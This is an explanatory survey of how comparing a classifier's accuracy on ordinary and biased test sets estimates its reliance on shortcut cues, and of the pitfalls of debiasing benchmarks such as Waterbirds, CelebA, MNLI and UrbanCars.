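# Clean and biased test accuracy as a measure of shortcut reliance, and the cost of debiasing

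## Shortcuts, and why an ordinary test set does not reveal them

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or whether a news article is fake. In machine learning, a training procedure fits the classifier's rule to a large set of correctly labeled examples, and the resulting rule may have little to do with what the people who set the task had in mind. A *shortcut cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task, such as the background behind the bird. To measure how much a classifier relies on a cue, researchers test it both on data where the cue does no harm and on data where the cue no longer points to the right label. They use the same two accuracies to judge *debiasing*, which is any change to the data, the training or the finished model meant to reduce the model's use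 of the cue. A debiasing method should raise accuracy where the cue misleads, but may lower it elsewhere.

Such cues can occur in data even when nobody has added them deliberately. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on a cow at the beach, and a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

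*Standard training* gives a model no reason to avoid this. It picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where x is an input, y its label, and the loss ℓ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. (The textbook name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.) A confident right answer lowers the average by the same amount whether it came from the cow or from the grass.

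A cue in the data does not always become a shortcut, though. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that colour almost always matched the digit, and trained a network to name the digit. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, it scored 50.3%, while a network trained on unrelated colours scored 96.4%. When the task was to name the colour instead, with the digit as the potential shortcut, the corresponding scores were 99.97% and 100%. They conclude that a cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the feature the network is meant to identify.

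An example is *aligned* if the cue points to its correct label and *conflicting* if the cue points to a wrong one. For instance, a waterbird on water is aligned, and a waterbird in a forest is conflicting. Some examples contain no cue, and *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) adds a "bias-neutral" category for them, since the usual two-way division works only if every example contains the cue in some form. Examples can also be divided more finely into *groups*, one for each combination of label and cue value. Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Many papers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups.

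### Why a random split hides the problem

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the collected data, train on most of it and test on the rest. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because after shuffling the cue predicts the label about equally well in both parts.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three work equally well on test images with the same arrangement, so accuracy on those images doesn't show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared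 in other places.

In real data the cue rarely predicts the label perfectly, but accuracy on a random test split can still hide the shortcut. Suppose 95% of the examples are aligned, and a classifier gets 99% of those right but only 40% of the conflicting ones. Its accuracy on the split is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 96%. A larger test set drawn the same way would only estimate that figure more precisely.

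### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

In a widely used dataset of real and fake news, the label coincides with the publisher, because the 21,417 articles labeled real come from Reuters and the 23,481 labeled fake come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 98% on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, matched that accuracy with simple linear classifiers based on word and word-pair frequencies. The best of them misclassified 68 of 7,766 test articles, an accuracy of 99.1%.

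Verma then trained a classifier on only the "subject" field attached to each article. It classified all the held-out data correctly, because genuine articles have one of two subject values and fake articles have one of six others.

That probe shows that any experiment that includes the subject field is unreliable, but it does not explain the 99.1%, since the text classifier had no access to the field. Verma therefore looked for giveaways in the text. The name Reuters appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19% of the articles in a naive test split also occur word for word in the training data. Removing the agency name and the duplicates only reduced F1, a score that combines the share of fake articles caught with the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the thousand most predictive words reduced it to 0.926. The strongest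 evidence for "genuine" was newswire conventions, such as "said" and the names of weekdays, and the strongest evidence for "fake" was web-page text such as "featured image". The shortcut cue here is house style, which filtering out single words cannot remove.

Only different data revealed the shortcuts. When Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, the best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that drop occurred because fake articles were much rarer in the new test data; with their share restored, F1 was 0.943. The models had more trouble with LIAR, a separate set of short political statements checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, where they all did worse than a rule that always answers "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words, against about 415 for the news articles, so some of the drop may come from the change of format, as Verma acknowledges. Even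 so, it is hard to interpret the original 99% as skill at judging truth.

In an Urdu news corpus the cue was article length. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found that its fake articles averaged 117 words and its genuine ones 35. A language model fine-tuned on this corpus reached an F1 of 0.929 on a random held-out fifth. Given a second Urdu corpus, half fake and half genuine but with long articles of both kinds, it called 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake. (Haroon reports this as an average F1 over both labels of 0.005. The counts imply about 0.34, and 0.005 looks like the score for genuine articles alone.)

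A held-out set drawn from the same source can also mislead researchers while they are choosing a model. Training has settings called *hyperparameters*, such as the size of each update or the number of passes over the data. Researchers usually try several values and keep the model that scores best on *validation data*, examples held out from training and separate from the test set. If the cue also predicts the label in the validation data, a model that depends on it will look like the best choice. Verma saw this in the test across subjects with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Its F1 was 0.9995 on the validation data but 0.26 on the test data, or 0.69 with the share of fake articles restored. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, add that when validation data contain very few conflicting examples, tuning becomes unreliable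 even for someone who knows what to look for.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI

Much of the research on debiasing uses the same few datasets, in which the cue is known.

**Waterbirds** is an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test images, each bird type is split evenly between the two backgrounds. To estimate average accuracy on a test set with the same mix as the training data, Sagawa and colleagues weight the accuracy for each combination of bird type and background by its share of the training images.

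**CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to say whether the person has blond hair, and the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Researchers can't manufacture more of these images, as they can with Waterbirds, so the test data are skewed too. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, count 180 blond men in the test split, so any accuracy for that group is a rough figure.

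**MNLI**, also written MultiNLI, is a set of 433,000 sentence pairs collected from ten genres of English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced it. Crowdworkers read a premise sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true given the premise (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one that might be either (neutral). Given the premise and one of these sentences, the classifier has to predict which of the three labels applies.

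The cue in MNLI is word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the training pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, and found 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 that were not. A model can therefore do well by assuming that overlap means entailment, even though "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". If counterexamples are as rare in the test set as in the training set, MNLI's 20,000 test pairs contain about thirteen, far too few to noticeably change the score. Half of the test pairs come from genres absent from the training data, but that does not help if the shortage of counterexamples comes from the crowdsourcing method, as McCoy and colleagues suspect.

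So they built **HANS**, a challenge set of 30,000 pairs generated from sentence templates. Every pair has full word overlap, and entailment is the right answer in exactly half. (Sagawa and colleagues also use MNLI, but their cue is negation words such as "never", so their MNLI groups have nothing to do with HANS.)

### Four kinds of test set

The test sets in this literature differ in what has become of the cue.

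| Test set | What the cue does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Predicts the label as well as it did in training | A random held-out part of the fake-news corpus |
| Cue-free | Is absent | Applause recordings without laughter, for a model trained on applause with laughter |
| Balanced | Is present but carries no information about the label | The Waterbirds test images, unweighted; HANS as a whole |
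| Reversed | Is present and points to a wrong label | Only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water; the non-entailment half of HANS |

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) blended a texture into small photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained simple classifiers on the features that several existing image models extract from the pictures. When the texture matched the object in every training image, average accuracy was 100% on an ordinary test set, 36% with the texture removed and 11% with the texture of a wrong class. When the texture matched the object only at chance level in training, the accuracies on the same three tests were 58%, 66% and 57%. Anyone comparing ordinary test scores would have picked the classifiers that had learned the texture.

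The share of aligned examples in a balanced set also depends on the number of labels. It is half with two labels but only 10% with ten, as in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), so a ten-label balanced set is already close to a reversed one. In the hardest version of Nam and colleagues' coloured digits, standard training gave 35.3% accuracy on the balanced set and 28.2% after they removed the aligned images.

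Papers use different names for these test sets. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026), whose applause recordings appear in the table, uses the label "CLN", for clean, only for cue-free data. Vitry and colleagues call data "biased" when the cue works as it did in training, so their biased set is an ordinary test set. Nam and colleagues call a balanced set "unbiased". The symbol ρ also varies. It is the share of aligned examples in *Bias In, Bias Out?* but the share of conflicting examples in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), so a high ρ means a strong cue in the first paper and a weak cue in the second.

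From here on, a *clean* test set is one in which the cue has not been made to mislead. It is either ordinary or cue-free, and we specify which. A *biased* test set contains the cue, but the link between cue and label seen in training has been removed (balanced) or flipped (reversed). We call such a set biased even if the paper that uses it does not.

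## How two test accuracies are compared to estimate reliance on a shortcut

Suppose a classifier names 96% of birds correctly on an ordinary test set but only 79% on a balanced one, where the background is no longer correlated with the species. Researchers usually conclude that the classifier was using the background. A classifier that ignored the background would give the same answer wherever the bird stood, so removing the correlation would not change its accuracy. If nothing else differs between the tests, the classifier's use of the background explains the drop.

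The weak point of this comparison is its assumption that the two tests differ only in the cue. Both tests have to use the same trained model, examples that are equally hard apart from the cue, and the same proportions of labels. The evaluator also has to know what the cue is. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe* that without cue annotations, it is hard to identify which cue a model has learned, even if its accuracy visibly drops.

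The simplest way to isolate a shortcut's effect is to test a classifier on the same images with and without the shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes classifiers trained on data in which some of the zebra photographs had a watermark. Each classifier was then tested on two versions of the same test set, one without watermarks and one with a watermark on every image. The animals and labels were identical in both versions, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the watermark. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than a quarter of the zebra training images had the watermark.

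*HullProbe* (2026) applies the same idea to single predictions in a ship classifier. The label depended on the superstructure, but a cue planted in the hull matched it in 90% of the training data. The test swaps the hull in a picture and checks whether the prediction flips. Across 45 configurations, including standard training and several debiasing methods, the share of flipped predictions had a correlation of −0.941 with worst-group accuracy. This is good evidence that worst-group accuracy tracks reliance on the cue when the cue is known and planted, though cues in natural data are messier.

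### Equal difficulty and equal labels

Editing a picture to change its cue can also make the picture harder to classify. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted some pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into nine classes, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A standard image network, ResNet-50, scored 96.2% on the original pictures and 76.3% when the new background came from a random class. But pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, so they also pasted objects onto new backgrounds from the *same* class, and the network scored 82.3%. Only the 6.0 points between 82.3% and 76.3% measure reliance on the background's class, since the other 13.9 points of the drop came with the pasting itself.

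Without that control, a second ResNet-50, trained only on the nine classes, would have seemed to rely on backgrounds about as much as the first. It scored 96.3% on the originals, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The drop from the originals to random backgrounds is 19.9 points for the first network and 20.7 for the second. When the drop is measured from same-class backgrounds instead, the second network's reliance is 14.3 points, more than twice the first's.

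A difference in label proportions between the two test sets can also produce a drop. Suppose a classifier ignores the background but gets 95% of landbirds and 75% of waterbirds right. It scores 91% on a test set with 80% landbirds and 85% on one with equal numbers of each, a six-point drop caused only by the change in proportions.

An uneven mix of labels can also make a useless classifier look good. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) reports an example from fairness research, where the "cue" is membership of a demographic group. In a task from an income dataset, when the two groups had equal shares within each label but one label was more common than the other, a classifier that always gave the same answer looked perfectly fair and was about as accurate as ordinary classifiers. Making all four combinations of label and group the same size cut its accuracy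 to 50%.

The result also depends on how the test data are balanced. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested a profession classifier for gender bias and found less bias after oversampling the test data than on the original test set. Subsampling reduced one measure of bias and increased another. The next section covers other causes of accuracy gaps.

### The mixture formula

Let *p* be the share of aligned examples in a test set, *a* the model's accuracy on aligned examples and *c* its accuracy on conflicting ones. If every example is one or the other, overall accuracy is the weighted average

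$$\text{Acc}(p) = p\,a + (1-p)\,c = c + p\,(a-c).$$

The *accuracy gap* is *a* − *c*. Accuracy plotted against *p* is a straight line whose slope is this gap. The value of *p* is 0 for a reversed test set, 0.5 for a balanced set with two labels, and close to 1 for an ordinary test set if the cue is strong.

Subtracting the balanced accuracy from the ordinary one gives

$$\text{Acc}(p) - \text{Acc}(0.5) = (p-0.5)(a-c).$$

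At *p* = 0.95, the drop between the two test sets is therefore only 45% of the gap. At *p* = 0.75, it would be 25% for the same model. Drops from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers also give *p*. Some papers use another starting point. *Sebra* (2025), for instance, measures gaps from ordinary accuracy, which it computes by weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data. With a single cue, that difference would be *p*(*a* − *c*).

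The formula can also recover an unreported accuracy. On Nam and colleagues' hardest coloured digits, the network scored 35.3% on the balanced set, a tenth of which is aligned, and 28.2% on the conflicting images. These figures imply an accuracy of (35.3 − 0.9 × 28.2) / 0.1, or about 99%, on the aligned images, where colour correctly indicates the digit.

This assumes that *a* and *c* stay the same when *p* changes. They may not, since "conflicting" includes both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If one is harder to classify than the other, changing their relative proportions changes *c*.

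### Three models

The table shows the formula applied to three invented models, with a cue that points to the right label in 95% of ordinary examples. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap | Ordinary | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 | 38 | 96.1 | 79 |
| B | 92 | 88 | 4 | 91.8 | 90 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

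Model A wins on the ordinary test set and Model B on the balanced one. To find where they cross, set their accuracies against each other. A is better when

$$98p + 60(1-p) > 92p + 88(1-p),$$

which simplifies to 6*p* > 28(1 − *p*), or *p* > 28/34 ≈ 0.82. A gains 6 points over B on each aligned example and loses 28 on each conflicting one, so aligned examples have to outnumber conflicting ones by nearly five to one before A is the better choice. Someone who is confident that the cue will keep working 95% of the time gives up 4.3 points by choosing B. If the cue might fail, as a background does when birds turn up in new places, those 4.3 points buy a lot of protection.

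Model C has no gap, so ranking models by the gap alone would put it first, even though it is less accurate than B on every possible mix. A small gap is desirable only if both accuracies are high.

The error rate on conflicting examples alone can overstate reliance on a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses this rate as a measure of shortcut bias. With two labels, every error on a conflicting example agrees with the cue, but some would have happened anyway. Model C gets 25% of conflicting examples wrong without using the cue. The paper treats errors on aligned examples as noise in its measure. Subtracting their rate gives (1 − *c*) − (1 − *a*), which is the accuracy gap. The gap is 25 − 25 = 0 points for Model C and 40 − 2 = 38 points for Model A.

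Models similar to Model C occur in practice. *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning* (2026) tests image classifiers on pictures that show only the object and on pictures that show only the cue. Debiasing should raise accuracy on the object-only pictures and lower it on the cue-only pictures. One approach, which uses uncertainty, lowered cue-only accuracy in some settings, but object-only accuracy often fell too, so it is hard to call the change a shift towards the object.

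### Mean-group and worst-group accuracy

Splitting the data by label as well as cue gives more detail. With *m* groups and accuracy Acc<sub>g</sub> in group *g*,

$$\text{mean-group} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g.$$

Mean-group accuracy weights every group equally, however rare it is. With four equal-sized groups it equals balanced accuracy, and like balanced accuracy it can hide a weak group when a strong one offsets it. For example, Model B's 88% on conflicting examples might be the average of 98% for landbirds on water and 78% for waterbirds on land. Its mean-group accuracy would still be 90% and its gap still 4 points. Only worst-group accuracy, at 78%, would reveal the low accuracy on waterbirds on land.

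Another reason to report worst-group accuracy is that it is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of groups and consider every possible mixture as a future test set. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it is lowest when the test set consists entirely of the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. Standard training on Waterbirds gave an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MNLI with negation words as the cue. Stopping standard training early on Waterbirds lowered the average only to 93.8%, but lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7%.

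Worst-group accuracy, however, covers only one group and depends on that group's make-up. It is a lower bound on accuracy for every group only if the groups themselves stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group at test time, which for Waterbirds meant a different mix of species. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the existing methods it tested on Waterbirds. In one comparison, a method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but dropped by about 34.7% after such a change.

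The worst group is often also the smallest, which makes its measured accuracy noisy. If a model correctly classifies 41% of the 180 blond men in CelebA's test split, the standard error from sampling alone is about 3.7 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 7 points higher or lower. Taking the minimum over several noisy groups also makes the estimate too low on average, because it tends to select a group whose measured accuracy is low by chance.

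### Three tests for medical images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained models to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in the ISIC 2017 dataset. They planted a cue in the training images, either faint noise over the whole picture or a small square in a fixed or random place. In the experiments below, the cue matched the label perfectly during training. They tested each model on a balanced set, a cue-free set and images from an outside source.

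Their debiasing method is a form of *knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another. They first trained a "teacher" on a fifth of the data, without the cue. They then trained a "student" on the remaining images, which contained the cue. The student learned to predict the labels and to match the teacher's predicted probabilities, both at the output and at intermediate layers.

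The scores are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The mixture formula does not apply to AUC, because AUC also compares images from different groups. The control in the table is a network given standard training on images that never contained the cue. CutMix is a rival method that replaces patches of training images with patches from other images.

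| Data and cue | Training | Balanced | Cue-free | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, noise | Control | 0.709 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| | Standard | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| | CutMix | 0.529 | 0.608 | 0.526 |
| | Distillation | 0.689 | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| ISIC, square in random place | Control | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.677 |
| | Standard | 0.612 | 0.745 | 0.556 |
| | CutMix | 0.781 | 0.797 | 0.529 |
| | Distillation | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.666 |

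The control's accuracy is almost the same with and without the squares, so the squares do not make the images harder to classify, as the basic inference requires. Under standard training, accuracy drops from 0.745 to 0.612 when uninformative squares appear, and the natural explanation is that the model relies on the squares as a cue.

The comparison is harder to interpret when the shortcut is noise, because even the control, which was trained without noise, falls from 0.754 to 0.709. Boland and colleagues suspect that noise destroys useful texture, so part of any drop on the noisy X-rays comes from the images being harder to classify.

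The network with standard training on noisy X-rays relies almost entirely on the noise, yet it scores about 0.49 on both the balanced and the cue-free set. The noise doesn't help predict the label in either set, so accuracy is near chance on both. Comparing only these two scores would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use the noise. Splitting the examples into aligned and conflicting ones reveals the reliance, because the network detected every collapsed lung in images with noise and none in images without it.

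The outside images, from MIMIC (a chest X-ray collection from another institution) and Fitzpatrick17k (a separate set of skin images), add a check for reliance on cues that nobody planted. The balanced and cue-free sets come from the same source as the training data, so any other quirk of that source still helps a model there. On ISIC with random squares, CutMix looked like a near-complete fix on those two sets, coming within about 0.03 of the control, but it scored 0.529 on the outside images, against 0.677 for the control.

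In the third column, the control itself falls from 0.811 to 0.677, so the outside skin images are harder or simply different, and only comparisons between models on the same outside set mean much. That set has just 69 images per class, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.05. In at least one odd result, standard training on ISIC with noise as the cue scored 0.498 on cue-free images from its own source but 0.645 on the outside ones. Distillation also had an advantage over CutMix, since its teacher had access to images known to be free of the cue.

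### One model, several seeds

Both accuracies have to come from the same trained model, because otherwise the pair may describe a model that does not exist. For example, Model A's 96.1% on the ordinary test set and Model B's 90% on the balanced one would together look like a single method with a drop of only 6.1 points. The mixture formula would then give accuracies of about 97% on aligned examples and 83% on conflicting ones, which neither model has. The same mistake can happen with a single method, for instance if the model is retrained with different settings before the clean test.

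Researchers can test whether the gap between one model's accuracies on two test sets is larger than chance would produce. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, did this for single words as cues. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like MNLI, 2,368 training pairs containing "nobody" have the label contradiction and only 13 have another label. The researchers collected the words most predictive of each label, then compared accuracy on test examples with the usual label for such a word and on examples with an unusual one. Accuracy pooled across both groups would not reveal reliance on these words, because favouring the usual label maximises it.

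The null hypothesis is that the two accuracies are equal. The test keeps the number of correct answers fixed, shuffles which examples are the correct ones, and calculates how often the usual-label set would do at least as well as it did. For SNLI and a dataset of duplicate questions, that probability was at most 2.3 × 10<sup>−17</sup> for every model. For a third dataset, QNLI, three models that differed only in their random seed had probabilities of 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053, so only two of the three show a bias by the usual 5% standard.

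The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed can change accuracy far more on biased test data than on ordinary data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary MNLI data, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On one kind of conflicting example in HANS, where the second sentence reuses words from the first in a different order, they scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

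With that much spread, comparing a single run of each method on those examples is nearly useless. Even if two methods were equally good, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). Averaging five runs of each would reduce it to 7.6 points, and averaging ten would reduce it to 5.4. A lucky seed could therefore make a debiasing method look successful, and ordinary accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

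Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated real differences in accuracy between seeds from chance differences due to a finite test set. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs, he estimated that true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary data and 0.257 points, more than seven times as much, on a test set of sketches. The differences between seeds on ordinary data are therefore mostly chance effects of the particular test images, while on shifted data some of the models really are better, for reasons Jordan does not know.

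The amount of variation between seeds depends on the task. In language-model fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that it was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test, which is ±3.4 points. It is sensible to compute both accuracies and the gap between them for each run, then report the mean and spread of all three. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) does this for average and worst-group accuracy over ten seeds.

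Averaging over more seeds does not remove the error from a small test set, though. Ten CelebA models are all tested on the same 180 blond men, so if those men happen to be unusually easy or hard to classify, the average accuracy will be too high or too low.

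## What an accuracy difference can miss or mistake for reliance

Even with a large test set and many seeds, a classifier can do worse on conflicting examples for reasons unrelated to the cue. Those examples may be harder to classify, or the training data may contain too few of them. Suppose a classifier ignores the background, computes one number from each picture, and answers "waterbird" if the number is above zero. The number is normally distributed, with a mean of +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. If its standard deviation is 1 in aligned pictures, the classifier gets 84% of them right. If the conflicting pictures are blurrier and the standard deviation there is 2, it gets 69% of them right, which is 15 points lower.

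Some papers still treat a performance gap as a direct measure of reliance. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) quantifies reliance by subtracting a model's average loss from its loss on the worst group. But this difference is positive whenever some groups are harder than others, even if the model doesn't rely on a shortcut.

In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) cite work by Khani and Liang in which adding the same amount of noise to every group's features was enough to create a disparity. They also find that a standard image network has more trouble with some pairs of classes than with others, and that the order of difficulty changes from one network to another. Two test sets that look equally hard to a person may therefore differ in difficulty for the model.

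Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built a dataset of animal and plant photographs from Asia and Europe, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. The cue, region, was almost useless. A simple classifier on features from a pretrained network could tell animals from plants but could not tell the two regions apart better than chance. After standard training, accuracy still varied across the four groups with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about half the 12.7 points on Waterbirds.

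A model may also fail on a biased test set because it can't do the task on those examples. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) suggests training the model further on a few examples from the biased set, then testing it again on both sets. If it does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the biased set, the weakness is in the model, and its earlier errors are poor evidence that it preferred the cue. If it gets worse on the original set, the two datasets conflict, for instance in their label proportions. The results can be ambiguous for a set like HANS, whose sentences come from templates, since a model might improve by learning to recognise the templates.

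### K, and benchmarks that disagree

Bell and colleagues argue that how much a cue contributes to a benchmark's difficulty depends on how often the cue and label occur together, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the real task. The usual statistic, mutual information, reflects only the first of these, so it would stay the same if someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with noise.

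Their own statistic, K, compares two models of the same design. One gets standard training. The other gets the same training, except that each example's weight in the loss is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much in total as the thousands of landbirds on land. If X and Y are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, M<sub>RW</sub> the reweighted model and M<sub>ERM</sub> the standard one, then

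$$K = \log\frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{RW})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{ERM})}.$$

K is zero if both models fit the worst group equally well, and positive if the reweighted model fits it better. The formula covers the whole group, but the published values are so small that they are probably per-example averages. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, a K of 1.32 means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the standard model.

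| Benchmark | Cue | K | Spread across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| Animals and plants | Region | 0.22 | 6.5 |
| ImageNetBG | Background | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | −0.15 | 10.8 |
| NICO++ | Setting, such as grass or dim light | −0.47 | 11.1 |

The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, in percentage points, after standard training. This spread is about the same for Waterbirds and NICO++ (a collection of photographs of objects in various settings), but reweighting helps the worst group in Waterbirds and hurts it in NICO++, which the spread alone would not show. The animals and plants dataset has small groups but a low K, so small groups alone do not produce a high K.

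K also behaved as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose when they strengthened the correlation between cue and label or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds had the same K as the original. When they replaced reweighting with another debiasing method, the new K values had a correlation of 0.97 with the old ones.

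This work was prompted by the fact that different benchmarks favor different debiasing methods. Bell and colleagues looked at the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published in 2023 for 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only a network's last layer on data with equal-sized groups, was the second worst on NICO++. Across methods, results on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even Waterbirds and CelebA results had only a mild positive correlation. The methods' scores were similarly spread out on Waterbirds (a standard deviation of 6.2 points) and NICO++ (5.8), so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the disagreement.

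Bell and colleagues therefore propose three requirements for a benchmark:

1. Standard training should produce unequal accuracy across groups.
2. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. The benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that have a similar K.

To check the third requirement, they calculate how well each pair of benchmarks agrees across methods, and how fast that agreement declines as the difference in K grows. A steeper decline is better. The rate of decline was 0.41 for Waterbirds and 0.34 for CelebA, but 0.03 for ImageNetBG and −0.04 for MultiNLI. They conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements and that MultiNLI fails the third.

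ImageNetBG consists of Xiao and colleagues' nine-class pictures before any cutting and pasting. In this collection it has no background labels, so its "groups" are the nine classes, and it has no test that would expose reliance on backgrounds. A network could be equally accurate on every class and still use backgrounds heavily. Xiao and colleagues found such heavy use in a network trained on those same classes.

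The objection to the MultiNLI verdict is that K depends on the model. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a K from an image network can't be compared with one from a language model. But their collection has only one other text benchmark, so MultiNLI's score on the third requirement has to rely on such comparisons. They add that they are criticising the use of MultiNLI for a purpose it was not designed for, not the dataset itself.

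They also acknowledge that all of their tests need group labels, that K detects a correlation less well as errors in those labels increase, and that a single outlier can make a standard deviation large. They give no cut-off, although the animals and plants dataset passes the second requirement with a spread of 2.96 points across methods and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16.

They advise anyone with a new dataset to calculate its K and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result for five of eight datasets, counting one tie, but the gains were mostly small. On MetaShift, which has photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, this approach did 7.7 points worse than choosing the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks.

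### Cues that the test leaves alone

A small accuracy gap can be as misleading as a large one. It may be small only because it was measured on training examples. Delzer and Bender found that networks often classified every conflicting training image correctly, because they had memorised them, but still did poorly on conflicting images in the validation and test data. The gap can also miss reliance on some cues, because data can contain several and a biased test set usually breaks the link between only one of them and the label.

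In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The task is to classify cars as urban (such as sedans) or country (such as trucks). Each training picture has two cues, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the car's type 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of pictures and both mislead in only 0.25%. The table gives accuracy on a test set with the same mix of cues as the training set, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues mislead. Group DRO is a debiasing method that minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, and its groups depend on which cue labels it is given.

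| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
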